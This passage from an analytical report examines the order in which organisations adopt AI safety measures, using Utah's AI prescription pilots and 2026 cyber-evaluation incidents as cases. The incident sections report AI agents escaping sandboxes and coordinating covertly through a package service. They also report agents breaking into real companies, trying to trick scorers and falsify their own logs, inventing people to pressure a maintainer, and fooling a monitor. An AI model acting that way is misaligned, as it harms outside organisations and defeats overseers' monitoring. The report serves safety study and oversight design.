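Deployers often put a measure first because someone outside the company wants it by a particular date. Customers can make such demands before they sign a contract, and Schellman reports that certifications and independent assessments are becoming more important when companies vet suppliers and ask for bids. Schellman profits from this demand, but the effect is plausible. A software firm that needs a certificate to bid for a bank's business will probably do the work that an auditor checks first. Customers can also lower a measure's priority, as regulated companies did with Anthropic's data retention.

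Regulators can make a safety measure a condition of launch. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company's AI product for a limited time if the agency in charge of those rules agrees. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires a company whose product includes generative AI to submit the test cases from its own red-teaming before the agreement is signed. Monthly data reports start after launch, so the company has to test first even if it would have preferred a different order.

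The European Union moved training forward in a similar way. Since February 2025, its AI Act has required companies that use AI to work on their staff's understanding of it. At the time, most of the rules for high-risk systems weren't due for another eighteen months. This may partly explain the increase in training in ISACA's poll, although the poll covers the whole world.

Utah also requires companies in its medical pilots to have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or to insure themselves, before they enroll any patients, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic, for example, has malpractice insurance for an AI that renews existing prescriptions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Insurers can add their own conditions to the state's, since they can refuse to cover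 an untested system.

The clearest example of a lawsuit is from 2024, when a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars because its website's chatbot had given him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travelers. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal disagreed and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The ruling gives companies a reason to check a chatbot's answers against their own policies before launch, but it doesn't show how many have done so.

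Deployers sometimes try to avoid such claims through their terms of service, which takes much less work than making a product safer. Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments, cannot do this in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla's terms from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. It also makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring.

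### Utah's acne pilot

Human review is among the measures deployers control most directly, and they use it in very different ways. In ISACA's poll, 36 percent of respondents said people approve most AI actions in advance, 26 percent said people review selected actions afterwards, and 11 percent said people step in only after an alert. Nolla's year-long pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, starts with approval in advance and loosens it in stages.

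Some limits apply from the first day and don't loosen. Nolla's AI examines a face scan and a questionnaire, and can choose only from creams and other topical treatments that the state has approved in advance. Fixed rules, called hard stops, block a case or send it to a physician if the patient is a minor, has severe acne, or is pregnant or breastfeeding.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
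|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No set number | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

The table follows the company's description, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which the state's answers largely match. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes lighter review at first and more frequent review later, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second, and a weekly sample in the third. To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious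 adverse events, and the state's written approval.

After Doctronic's pilot, Utah had its medical licensing board review the next pilot earlier, the kind of dated change that surveys rarely catch. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the Doctronic agreement only after the fact and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state let the pilot continue but set up a working group with the board, which now sees proposals before the state approves them.

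### What the first 100 cases can reveal

Suppose a fault in the AI affects a share p of patients, each patient's case is independent of the others, and the physicians recognize the fault whenever they see it. The chance that it appears at least once in n cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that affects 1 patient in 100 has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in the first 100 cases, while one that affects 1 in 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance.

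| Cases reviewed | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault | Highest fault rate still plausible if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 250 | 92% | 22% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 0.1% |

The last column gives the fault rate at which a run of cases with no faults would still happen 5 percent of the time. After 100 clean cases, a fault could still affect 3 patients in 100. That may be acceptable if the fault involves a cream that irritates the skin, but not if it involves a drug that can damage a fetus.

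Real physicians also miss some faults. If a reviewer recognizes the fault 80 percent of the time, the chance of catching a 1-in-100 fault in the first stage falls from 63 to 55 percent. With two such reviewers, the chance is 62 percent if they work independently.

Physicians don't always agree with each other either. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals that the AI recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case and usually thought no more was needed. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases. The agreement rate therefore depends on how the state counts disagreements. If each of Nolla's two physicians independently agrees with the AI 95 percent of the time, both will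 agree with it only about 90 percent of the time.

The 95 percent target is also a noisy test because it covers only 100 cases. An AI that physicians would agree with 92 percent of the time in the long run has an 18 percent chance of reaching the target by luck, and an AI at exactly 95 percent has a 38 percent chance of missing it. The target weights all disagreements equally, so five disagreements about the strength of a cream count the same as five dangerous prescriptions. That is why Utah also requires that the AI miss no hard stops.

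But a record without missed hard stops is weak evidence if few patients should have triggered one. Suppose the rule for pregnancy fails one time in five, and only five of the first 100 patients are pregnant. The AI would have a 33 percent chance of handling all five correctly. Nolla can run hundreds of invented cases through the system before launch instead of waiting for such patients. Utah also has outside auditors stress-test the hard stops in its pilots.

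### Loosening review by case count

Loosening review after a set number of cases is reasonable when errors are common or mild. For rare and serious errors, the state would need far more cases. A 95 percent chance of seeing a fault at least once requires about 3/p cases, where p is the probability of the fault in each case, so a 1-in-10,000 fault requires about 30,000. If two physicians spent three minutes each on every case, the review would take 3,000 physician-hours. It makes more sense to keep the AI away from treatments where such a fault could do serious harm, as Utah has done by excluding pills.

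The count should also apply to each kind of case separately. Doctronic's agreement originally allowed the pilot to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but Utah changed this to 250 within each group of drugs. With ten equally common groups, the old rule would have meant about 25 cases in each. A fault that affected 2 percent of patients in one group would have had a 40 percent chance of appearing before the review loosened, compared with 99 percent under the new rule. Nolla's face scan may have a similar problem, because 100 patients may include very few with a particular skin color.

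When reviewers check only a sample of prescriptions, rare errors can go unnoticed for a long time. If Nolla's AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third stage and got one wrong each month, a 10 percent sample would take about ten months on average to include an error. That is longer than the third stage can last in a one-year pilot. Physicians would probably hear about an error sooner if the treatment caused a noticeable side effect. If the treatment just didn't work, the patient might attribute that to the acne rather than to the prescription.

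Utah's plan partly addresses this problem by making the loosening reversible. After a severe adverse event or a critical system failure, the company has to tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription. This limits how many patients a fault can harm, but only after somebody notices it. The minimum lengths also help, because a popular app could sign up 100 patients in a day, while some side effects take weeks to appear.

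A case count is also useful only while the system stays the same. Doctronic's physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31 percent of the cases it escalated for clinical reasons, and one of the founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might well be an improvement, but the cases physicians had already reviewed would provide little evidence about any errors the change introduced. The same problem arises when a supplier updates the model, possibly without much warning. After either kind of change, the deployer should bring back full review and restart the count.

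## What incident reviews show about measures adopted too late

Companies often prioritize a safety measure only after something goes wrong, much as Utah's plan brings back full physician review after a severe adverse event. Incident reviews usually give dates, so readers can use them to check whether a measure came too late.

Almost any accident review will find that something was missing, which proves little about the order of measures. It's more informative to ask the same five questions about each case:

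1. Which measure was in place?
2. Which measure was missing?
3. Did the measure in place depend on the missing one?
4. Did anyone know about the gap?
5. Would the missing measure probably have prevented the harm or ended it sooner?

If a measure already in place depended on the missing one, the organization adopted measures in the wrong order. Otherwise, it may just have had too few measures. It also matters whether the organization knew about the gap, because leaving a known gap open is a choice, but an organization unaware of the gap couldn't have ranked the missing measure at all.

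### Testing models with their safeguards off

The most useful cases come from 2026, when AI models attacked real organizations during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In these tests, an AI agent has to break into a practice target, often to retrieve hidden text called a flag. Testers switch off the filters that normally stop the model from hacking.

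Such a test is a safety measure, because a company needs to know what a model can do before it chooses safeguards. But the test removes other safety measures while it runs. Safety during the test then depends on the sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to contain the agent, and on someone monitoring the agent.

OpenAI later measured the effect of the missing safeguards and reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions can reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than 100-fold. For example, if a model with that setup tries to break out in 1 of 10,000 runs and the sandbox stops 99 of 100 attempts, the model gets out once in a million runs. If it tries in 1 of 100 runs without the setup, it gets out once in 10,000. To bring the risk back down to one in a million, the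 sandbox would have to stop 9,999 of 10,000 attempts, which is hard when the model is good at finding flaws.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, yet the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI meant them to work offline and separately, but they started leaving each other messages in an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used flaws in that service to reach the internet. Then they broke into Hugging Face, which they thought might host material about the test.

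The main break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not about the break-in, led staff to the agents. On July 20, nine days after the main break-in began, they found that these agents had carried it out. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

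OpenAI had another model escape that summer. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day earlier the company had described how an unreleased model got out of its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

During tests that asked agents to hack, OpenAI had a sandbox, network controls and general security monitoring in place, but no monitor that read each agent's reasoning and actions. It had already built such monitors, but first used them on most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, where the work mostly didn't involve hacking.

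Some people at OpenAI knew about part of the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff who let the test continue after the June 27 alert had worked out that agents were using the package service as an improvised message board and to move through the network. The leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't know about the message board.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That's plausible, but OpenAI also says it used findings from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognizing this kind of behavior in past records. A monitor improved using one incident should do well on that incident but may do worse on the next.

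An earlier alert might not have been enough, because the people who received the June alert understood roughly what was happening and let it continue. Staff also need a rule for how to respond to an alert. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitor and this rule together would probably have prevented the break-in, but it's harder to say whether the monitor alone would have.

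### The outside review of OpenAI's incident

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the incident for METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into giving them credit for impossible tasks.

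The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, they succeeded at some point, though only on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records. But if agents learn to edit the logs, more monitoring won't help much.

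This review confirms a good deal about what the agents did from July 7 to July 13, but very little about the order of OpenAI's safety measures. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's planned fixes. So outsiders have only OpenAI's account of who knew about the gap and whether a better monitor would have helped, which are the last two questions of the test. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review, although the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

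### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23, two days after the disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organizations.

All three incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that creates such evaluations for Anthropic. The models were told that they had no internet access, but the report explains that they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

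- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour. It used what it stole from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, realized later that the target was real, and stopped.

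The search had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

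That is reassuring, but perhaps less than the huge number makes it seem. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because Mythos 5 had argued convincingly that everything around it was simulated. The reviewer in the large search did find that case, so it wasn't fooled in the same way, but a model that checks similar models may share some of their blind spots.

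Anthropic had the tests, a prompt that described the environment as offline, and automated reviews of a sample of transcripts. But nobody had properly checked that the environment was offline, and nobody watched these runs live. The tests depended on that check because the prompt did not close the connection. The prompt may even have made things worse by giving the models a reason to think that real systems were fake.

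The check would have taken very little time and would almost certainly have prevented all four incidents. A live monitor could also have helped, because each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Even if someone had read the January transcript a few weeks later, Anthropic could have looked for open connections in the partner's other tests before April, when the next incidents began.

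Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection. Irregular told Axios on July 30 that its own investigation was ongoing. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual traffic before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. In a September 2 letter, he complained that the company hadn't answered. If nobody was responsible for reviewing the logs, this would be another case of the ownership problem between companies.

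Casar also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair, since the first search took about a day once somebody decided to do it, and the January transcript had been available for six months. But nobody had accused Anthropic of anything, and the first two affected organizations it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins, so the company could probably have kept quiet.

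METR agreed to investigate these incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate, lighter investigation based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions.

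### The UK AI Security Institute

Unlike the organizations in the other two cases, AISI left the internet connection open on purpose. It wanted to measure what a model could do with a real attacker's resources, and the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

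In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that human vigilance prevented it.

All this happened from July 25 to July 28, after OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic had stopped its own tests, though Anthropic didn't announce its incidents until July 30. AISI knew that the connection was open. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and concedes that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations, so here, too, the measure existed but didn't cover the riskiest test.

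| Case | Began | Discovered | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days | An alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic, other three incidents | April at the earliest | July 24 | Up to about 3 months | A search after OpenAI's disclosure |
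| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days | An alert about data leaving a test system |

AISI had no monitor for these tests either, but its agents sent data out of AISI's own systems, where a security team was looking for unusual traffic. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Anthropic's agents worked in environments built by a partner, and the delay was far longer. General security monitoring seems to be a decent substitute for a special monitor if somebody is watching the network the agents' traffic passes through.

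### Sequence failures and alignment failures

These incidents are sequence failures because testers ran the dangerous test before they had the internet connection check it depended on. They are also alignment failures, since a well-behaved model wouldn't attack a real company just because it could reach one.

On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had reason to think that everything they saw was simulated. On September 9, it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now saw two kinds of misalignment in the incidents: the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

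The new view rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed what they could see. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when the signs that it was on the real internet were clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw hints that nobody had authorized the attack. Clearer instructions, one of the cheapest measures, would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7 but less with Mythos 5.

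Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline. That is compatible with blaming the models. If harm requires both network access and a model willing to misuse it, either removing the access or fixing the model would prevent all of the harm. The harm therefore can't be divided into percentages caused by each, since both would be 100 percent.

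Under the scheduling model, closing the connection comes before alignment because it prevents far more harm for the time it takes. Closing the connection takes days at most, and nobody knows how long alignment will take. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, which is still far too often to leave the connection open.

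OpenAI's case shows the risk of relying on the sandbox alone. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, which was supposed to be sealed, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. Checking the configuration would have caught Anthropic's problem but probably not OpenAI's.

### What moved up afterward

All three organizations stopped tests first and then added the monitoring that had been missing. On July 20, OpenAI blocked the evaluation behind the incident, and by July 25 it had stopped all work with the main model involved. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. By late August some work had resumed, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning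 or in tests. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It built a classifier that recognizes attempts to break out of a test, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. It also wrote rules for outside organizations that test unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards:

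- By default, the environment has no internet access, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to break out of the sandbox under close human supervision, and the tester fixes what it finds.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution.
- The prompt gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access").
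- A live monitor ends any run that goes out of bounds.

The rule about solutions may be the least obvious one, because before July few people would have thought of checking for broken tasks as a security measure. At OpenAI, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack, and some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

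Both companies got monitoring working on these tests within about six weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. This suggests that the measure had been practical for some time but mainly hadn't been a priority, especially at OpenAI, which only had to extend a system it already used. But engineers can build something faster when the whole company has stopped to wait for it, and by then they also knew what to look for.

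Anthropic's reassignment of about 150 engineers began in April, so it doesn't belong on this list. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, before anyone knew about the incidents. The company had spent months on a broad hardening program that largely overlooked its tests. Anthropic's explanation is that a practice range full of fictional companies may look low-risk because nothing inside it is real. People had apparently considered what an intruder could steal from the range, but not what the agent could do if it got out.

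### The flattering ChatGPT update

Adopting safety measures too late can also cause trouble in ordinary product releases. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it far too agreeable. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week later, explains what went wrong.

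Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and its usual safety evaluations, had expert testers talk to the model, and let a small number of users try it. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy under control.

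The new signal needed a test for sycophancy because people often like flattery. The trial with users couldn't replace that test because it measured whether people liked the model, which is close to what the ratings had trained it to achieve. The training and the check were therefore likely to fail together. The two AI judges in Yang's experiment had a similar problem.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and researchers were working on related problems, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

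A sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem, but only if a bad result could have stopped the release. OpenAI seems to have recognized this, because it promised to add such tests and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch. The harm was fairly brief, since OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began to restore the old version the next day. Flattery, unlike weak isolation, is visible to millions of users.

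### Uber's test vehicle

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

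The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. When it detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, a programmed delay kept it from braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because the software raised many false alarms. The company relied on the driver to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

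| Question | Answer for Uber |
|---|---|
| In place | A human operator, with a camera facing her |
| Missing | The car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber switched off while its own software was driving; a second operator, whom Uber had removed about five months earlier; effective supervision of operators |
| Dependency | The software needed an attentive operator, and attention over many uneventful hours needs supervision |
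| Known | Uber had chosen to switch off the brakes and remove the second operator, and its managers could check the camera recordings but rarely did |
| Likely effect | In simulations by Volvo, which made the car, the factory braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and greatly reduced the speed in the other three |

Uber took away a safety measure before its replacement was ready. It turned off the factory system because that system's radar could interfere with Uber's own, and it removed the second operator because that person mainly recorded data, which one operator could now do with a tablet. But the second operator would also have noticed if the first stopped watching. Removing that person made supervising the remaining operator more urgent, and Uber does not seem to have given it higher priority.

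After the crash, Uber went back to two operators per car, began monitoring them in real time and kept the car's built-in automatic braking on. The NTSB mainly blamed the operator's distraction, but it also criticized Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and the safety culture behind both.

The NTSB's review is stronger evidence than the AI companies' own reviews because the NTSB has legal powers to get documents, has no product to protect, and tested the missing measure with simulations run by someone else. But its review took 20 months, while OpenAI published its technical report five weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, when other developers could still use the lessons in their next round of tests.

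### Hindsight and selection

A missing measure tends to look more urgent after something has gone wrong. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found a related effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people descriptions of little-known events, such as a war in Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. People who were told that a certain outcome had happened rated it as more likely than people who were told nothing about the outcome did, even when what they were told was false.

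The staff who let OpenAI's test continue on June 27 didn't know about Hugging Face. Judging their decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had handled that spring and how many had been harmless. If they had seen a hundred alerts about agents poking around in a hacking test, all of them harmless, many sensible people would have made the same mistake.

Reviews also mostly cover failures, because people rarely investigate a test that went well. Suppose 100 teams run risky tests, 80 of them without a live monitor, and each team has a 10 percent chance of an incident with or without one. On average, eight incidents will occur at teams without a monitor and two at teams with one. Someone who reads the ten reviews will find that 80 percent mention a missing monitor and may conclude that monitors are essential. But 80 percent of all the teams had no monitor, so the reviews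 are not evidence either way.

Monitors almost certainly help. The evidence is that people can see how they work and test them on old transcripts, not that so many incidents happened without one. Anthropic's tests on old transcripts deserve some trust because some of the results were unflattering. Its live monitor caught the behavior reliably, and the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents, but the monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the worst one. A better test would use another company's incident. For example, OpenAI could run its monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript that Anthropic has published, which the monitor presumably hasn't learned from.

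Asking what an organization knew before the harm gives some protection against hindsight, because the answer depends on what people wrote or did at the time. By that test, Uber is the clearest case of a measure that came too late, since its own decisions created the gap. OpenAI's two cases are also fairly strong, because staff had noticed warning signs both times. Anthropic's case is weaker evidence of bad prioritizing. The company didn't know the connection was open, so it couldn't have decided to leave it that way, although it did decide how carefully to check.

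### An odd order that did no harm

Some organizations adopt safety measures in an unusual order without apparent consequences. AISI gave agents open internet access before it had a monitor to watch them, which it considered an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models. Based on dependencies alone, the monitor should have come first, but AISI learned a lot from the tests about what the models could do, and it has reported no comparable incident from that period. Waiting for a monitor would have delayed the tests and might not have prevented any incidents.

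AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for behavior that nobody noticed, so the record could still change. Anthropic's record appeared clean until someone searched the transcripts. Its later scans also found that models had taken advantage of faulty settings in various sandboxes, without compromising anything outside them. No one would have written a review of these faults if the more serious incidents hadn't led Anthropic to look.

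An order of adopting safety measures that does no harm with one model can become dangerous with the next. Even after 122 runs of an older model without an incident, an incident rate of about 2.5 percent would still be plausible, by the same calculation as for Utah's first 100 patients, and those runs would be very weak evidence about Mythos 5. AISI's mistake was probably failing to set a date for reconsidering its original decision, rather than the decision itself. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

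## Ways to correct the order

Small changes like AISI's new rule for internet access can improve the order of safety work even when nobody can forecast the risks well. Companies have five fairly practical options: checking prerequisites before a launch, writing down the safety argument, reserving staff for work that earns no credit, giving outside evaluators access, and collecting reports of near misses.

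### A dependency check before launch

A dependency check is meant to stop a company from relying on a measure whose prerequisite is missing, such as a monitor without logs. Before a launch or a risky test, the team lists every measure it is counting on. Each owner writes down what their measure needs to work, and someone else tests those prerequisites. If one fails, the team either delays the launch or test, or crosses the measure off the list and decides whether the others are enough.

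Here is a hypothetical check by a developer about to run a hacking test on a new model and give contractors access to it.

| Measure | What it needs | How to test that | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | No route to the internet | Try to load an outside website from inside | The page loads, so the test waits |
| Monitor | Logs of every agent's actions | Stage 20 forbidden actions | It catches all 20 |
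| Alerts | Someone awake who may stop the run | Send a practice alert at 3 a.m. | The run stops after 12 minutes |
| Filter | To be switched on everywhere | Send a forbidden request through each platform | The contractor platform answers it, so access waits |

The first and last rows match faults that Anthropic overlooked for months, and each of these tests would take a few hours at most. The second result is weaker than it looks, because a monitor that misses 14 percent of forbidden actions would still catch all 20 about 5 percent of the time.

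Even prerequisites that everyone expects to hold are worth testing. If five prerequisites are each independently 95 percent likely to hold, there is only about a 77 percent chance that all five do.

METR used something similar in 2025 when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. It asked the company to fill in a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. METR couldn't publish the answers, so outsiders don't know whether any of the assumptions were false.

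The best evidence on checklists comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared results at eight hospitals around the world before and after staff began using a 19-item list. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 percent. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found almost no change across 101 hospitals after the province told them to use such lists. Ontario's death rate was already low, at 0.71 percent, which left less room to improve. Some teams may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks, which is probably the biggest danger for an AI company facing a launch date.

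A team can also be misled by testing a safety measure in a different system from the one it needs to protect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI companies could learn from past disasters, describes how Boeing defended a new subsystem of its 737 MAX airliner by telling regulators that it had worked well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version had important differences that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed. A developer makes the same mistake if it tests a filter on its public product and assumes that the filter also works on its contractor platforms.

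### A written safety argument

A dependency check only describes safety measures as they stand on the day it is done. People can later weaken them a little at a time, the drift that Rasmussen described. A written safety argument makes this harder. The company states a claim, such as "this model gives novices little help with biological weapons", and lists the evidence and safeguards it rests on. Anyone who later wants to change one of those safeguards has to revise the argument too.

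Karnofsky saw Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards report discourage people from weakening the company's filter. With the report in place, a product lead who wants to weaken the filter has to give an explanation that the board and the public will accept, whereas without it the person defending the filter would have to win an argument with the product lead. Karnofsky likes that this slows down risky changes without ruling any out.

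This is one insider's impression, though, and Karnofsky doesn't say how many changes people dropped. The effect also depends on there being a next update and on someone reading it.

Safety arguments have failed in other fields. In 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the plane's formal safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The contractor had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, but gave the impression that the work was finished. Haddon-Cave found that people had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

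A safety case can also go out of date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case state how long it is valid and what behavior would invalidate it. The reviewed case depended on the claim that a Google DeepMind model lacked certain abilities, such as understanding its own situation well enough to deceive people. The company is working to improve some of these abilities because they also make a model more useful.

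### Staff for work that earns no credit

GovAI suggests minimum staffing for Anthropic's roadmap goals. This would give people time for the "unsexy" security work that Karnofsky worried about, which neither a checklist nor a report does. GovAI expects it to cost relatively little and to make the company noticeably more accountable.

The two-task model of filter and security work shows what a minimum can do. When executives paid a reward of 6 for filter work, the team put 12 units of effort into the filter and none into security. Suppose the company now requires at least 4 units of security effort. The team's best choice for the filter becomes

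a = m + w − kb = 6 + 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 10

The filter loses 2 units of effort and security gains 4. Since an attacker looks for the weaker of the two, that's a good trade. However, the team now does 14 units of work instead of 12, so the company probably has to hire someone or do less of something else.

To keep staff reserved for safety work, a company needs to name them and set a rule about who can reassign them. It could assign four engineers to security hardening for a year, let only the head of safety move them, and publish how many weeks they actually spent on it. Publishing the weeks matters because product teams tend to borrow people "just for this launch". OpenAI published no comparable record for the computing power it pledged to alignment.

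Google has used a comparable rule for the engineers who keep its services running. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google staff, explains that the company caps these engineers' routine operational work at 50 percent of their time, so that the rest goes to improvements that prevent future trouble. If the routine work exceeds the cap, managers can send the excess back to the team that built the product. This gives that team a reason to build products that cause less trouble, which offers a way out of the capability trap. The book doesn't compare Google's practice with any alternative, so it's unclear how much the cap itself helps.

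A minimum amount of staff time for safety work doesn't guarantee that the work is good. A manager who has to give up four engineers may not choose the best four, and a company can meet a quota by relabeling existing work as safety work.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

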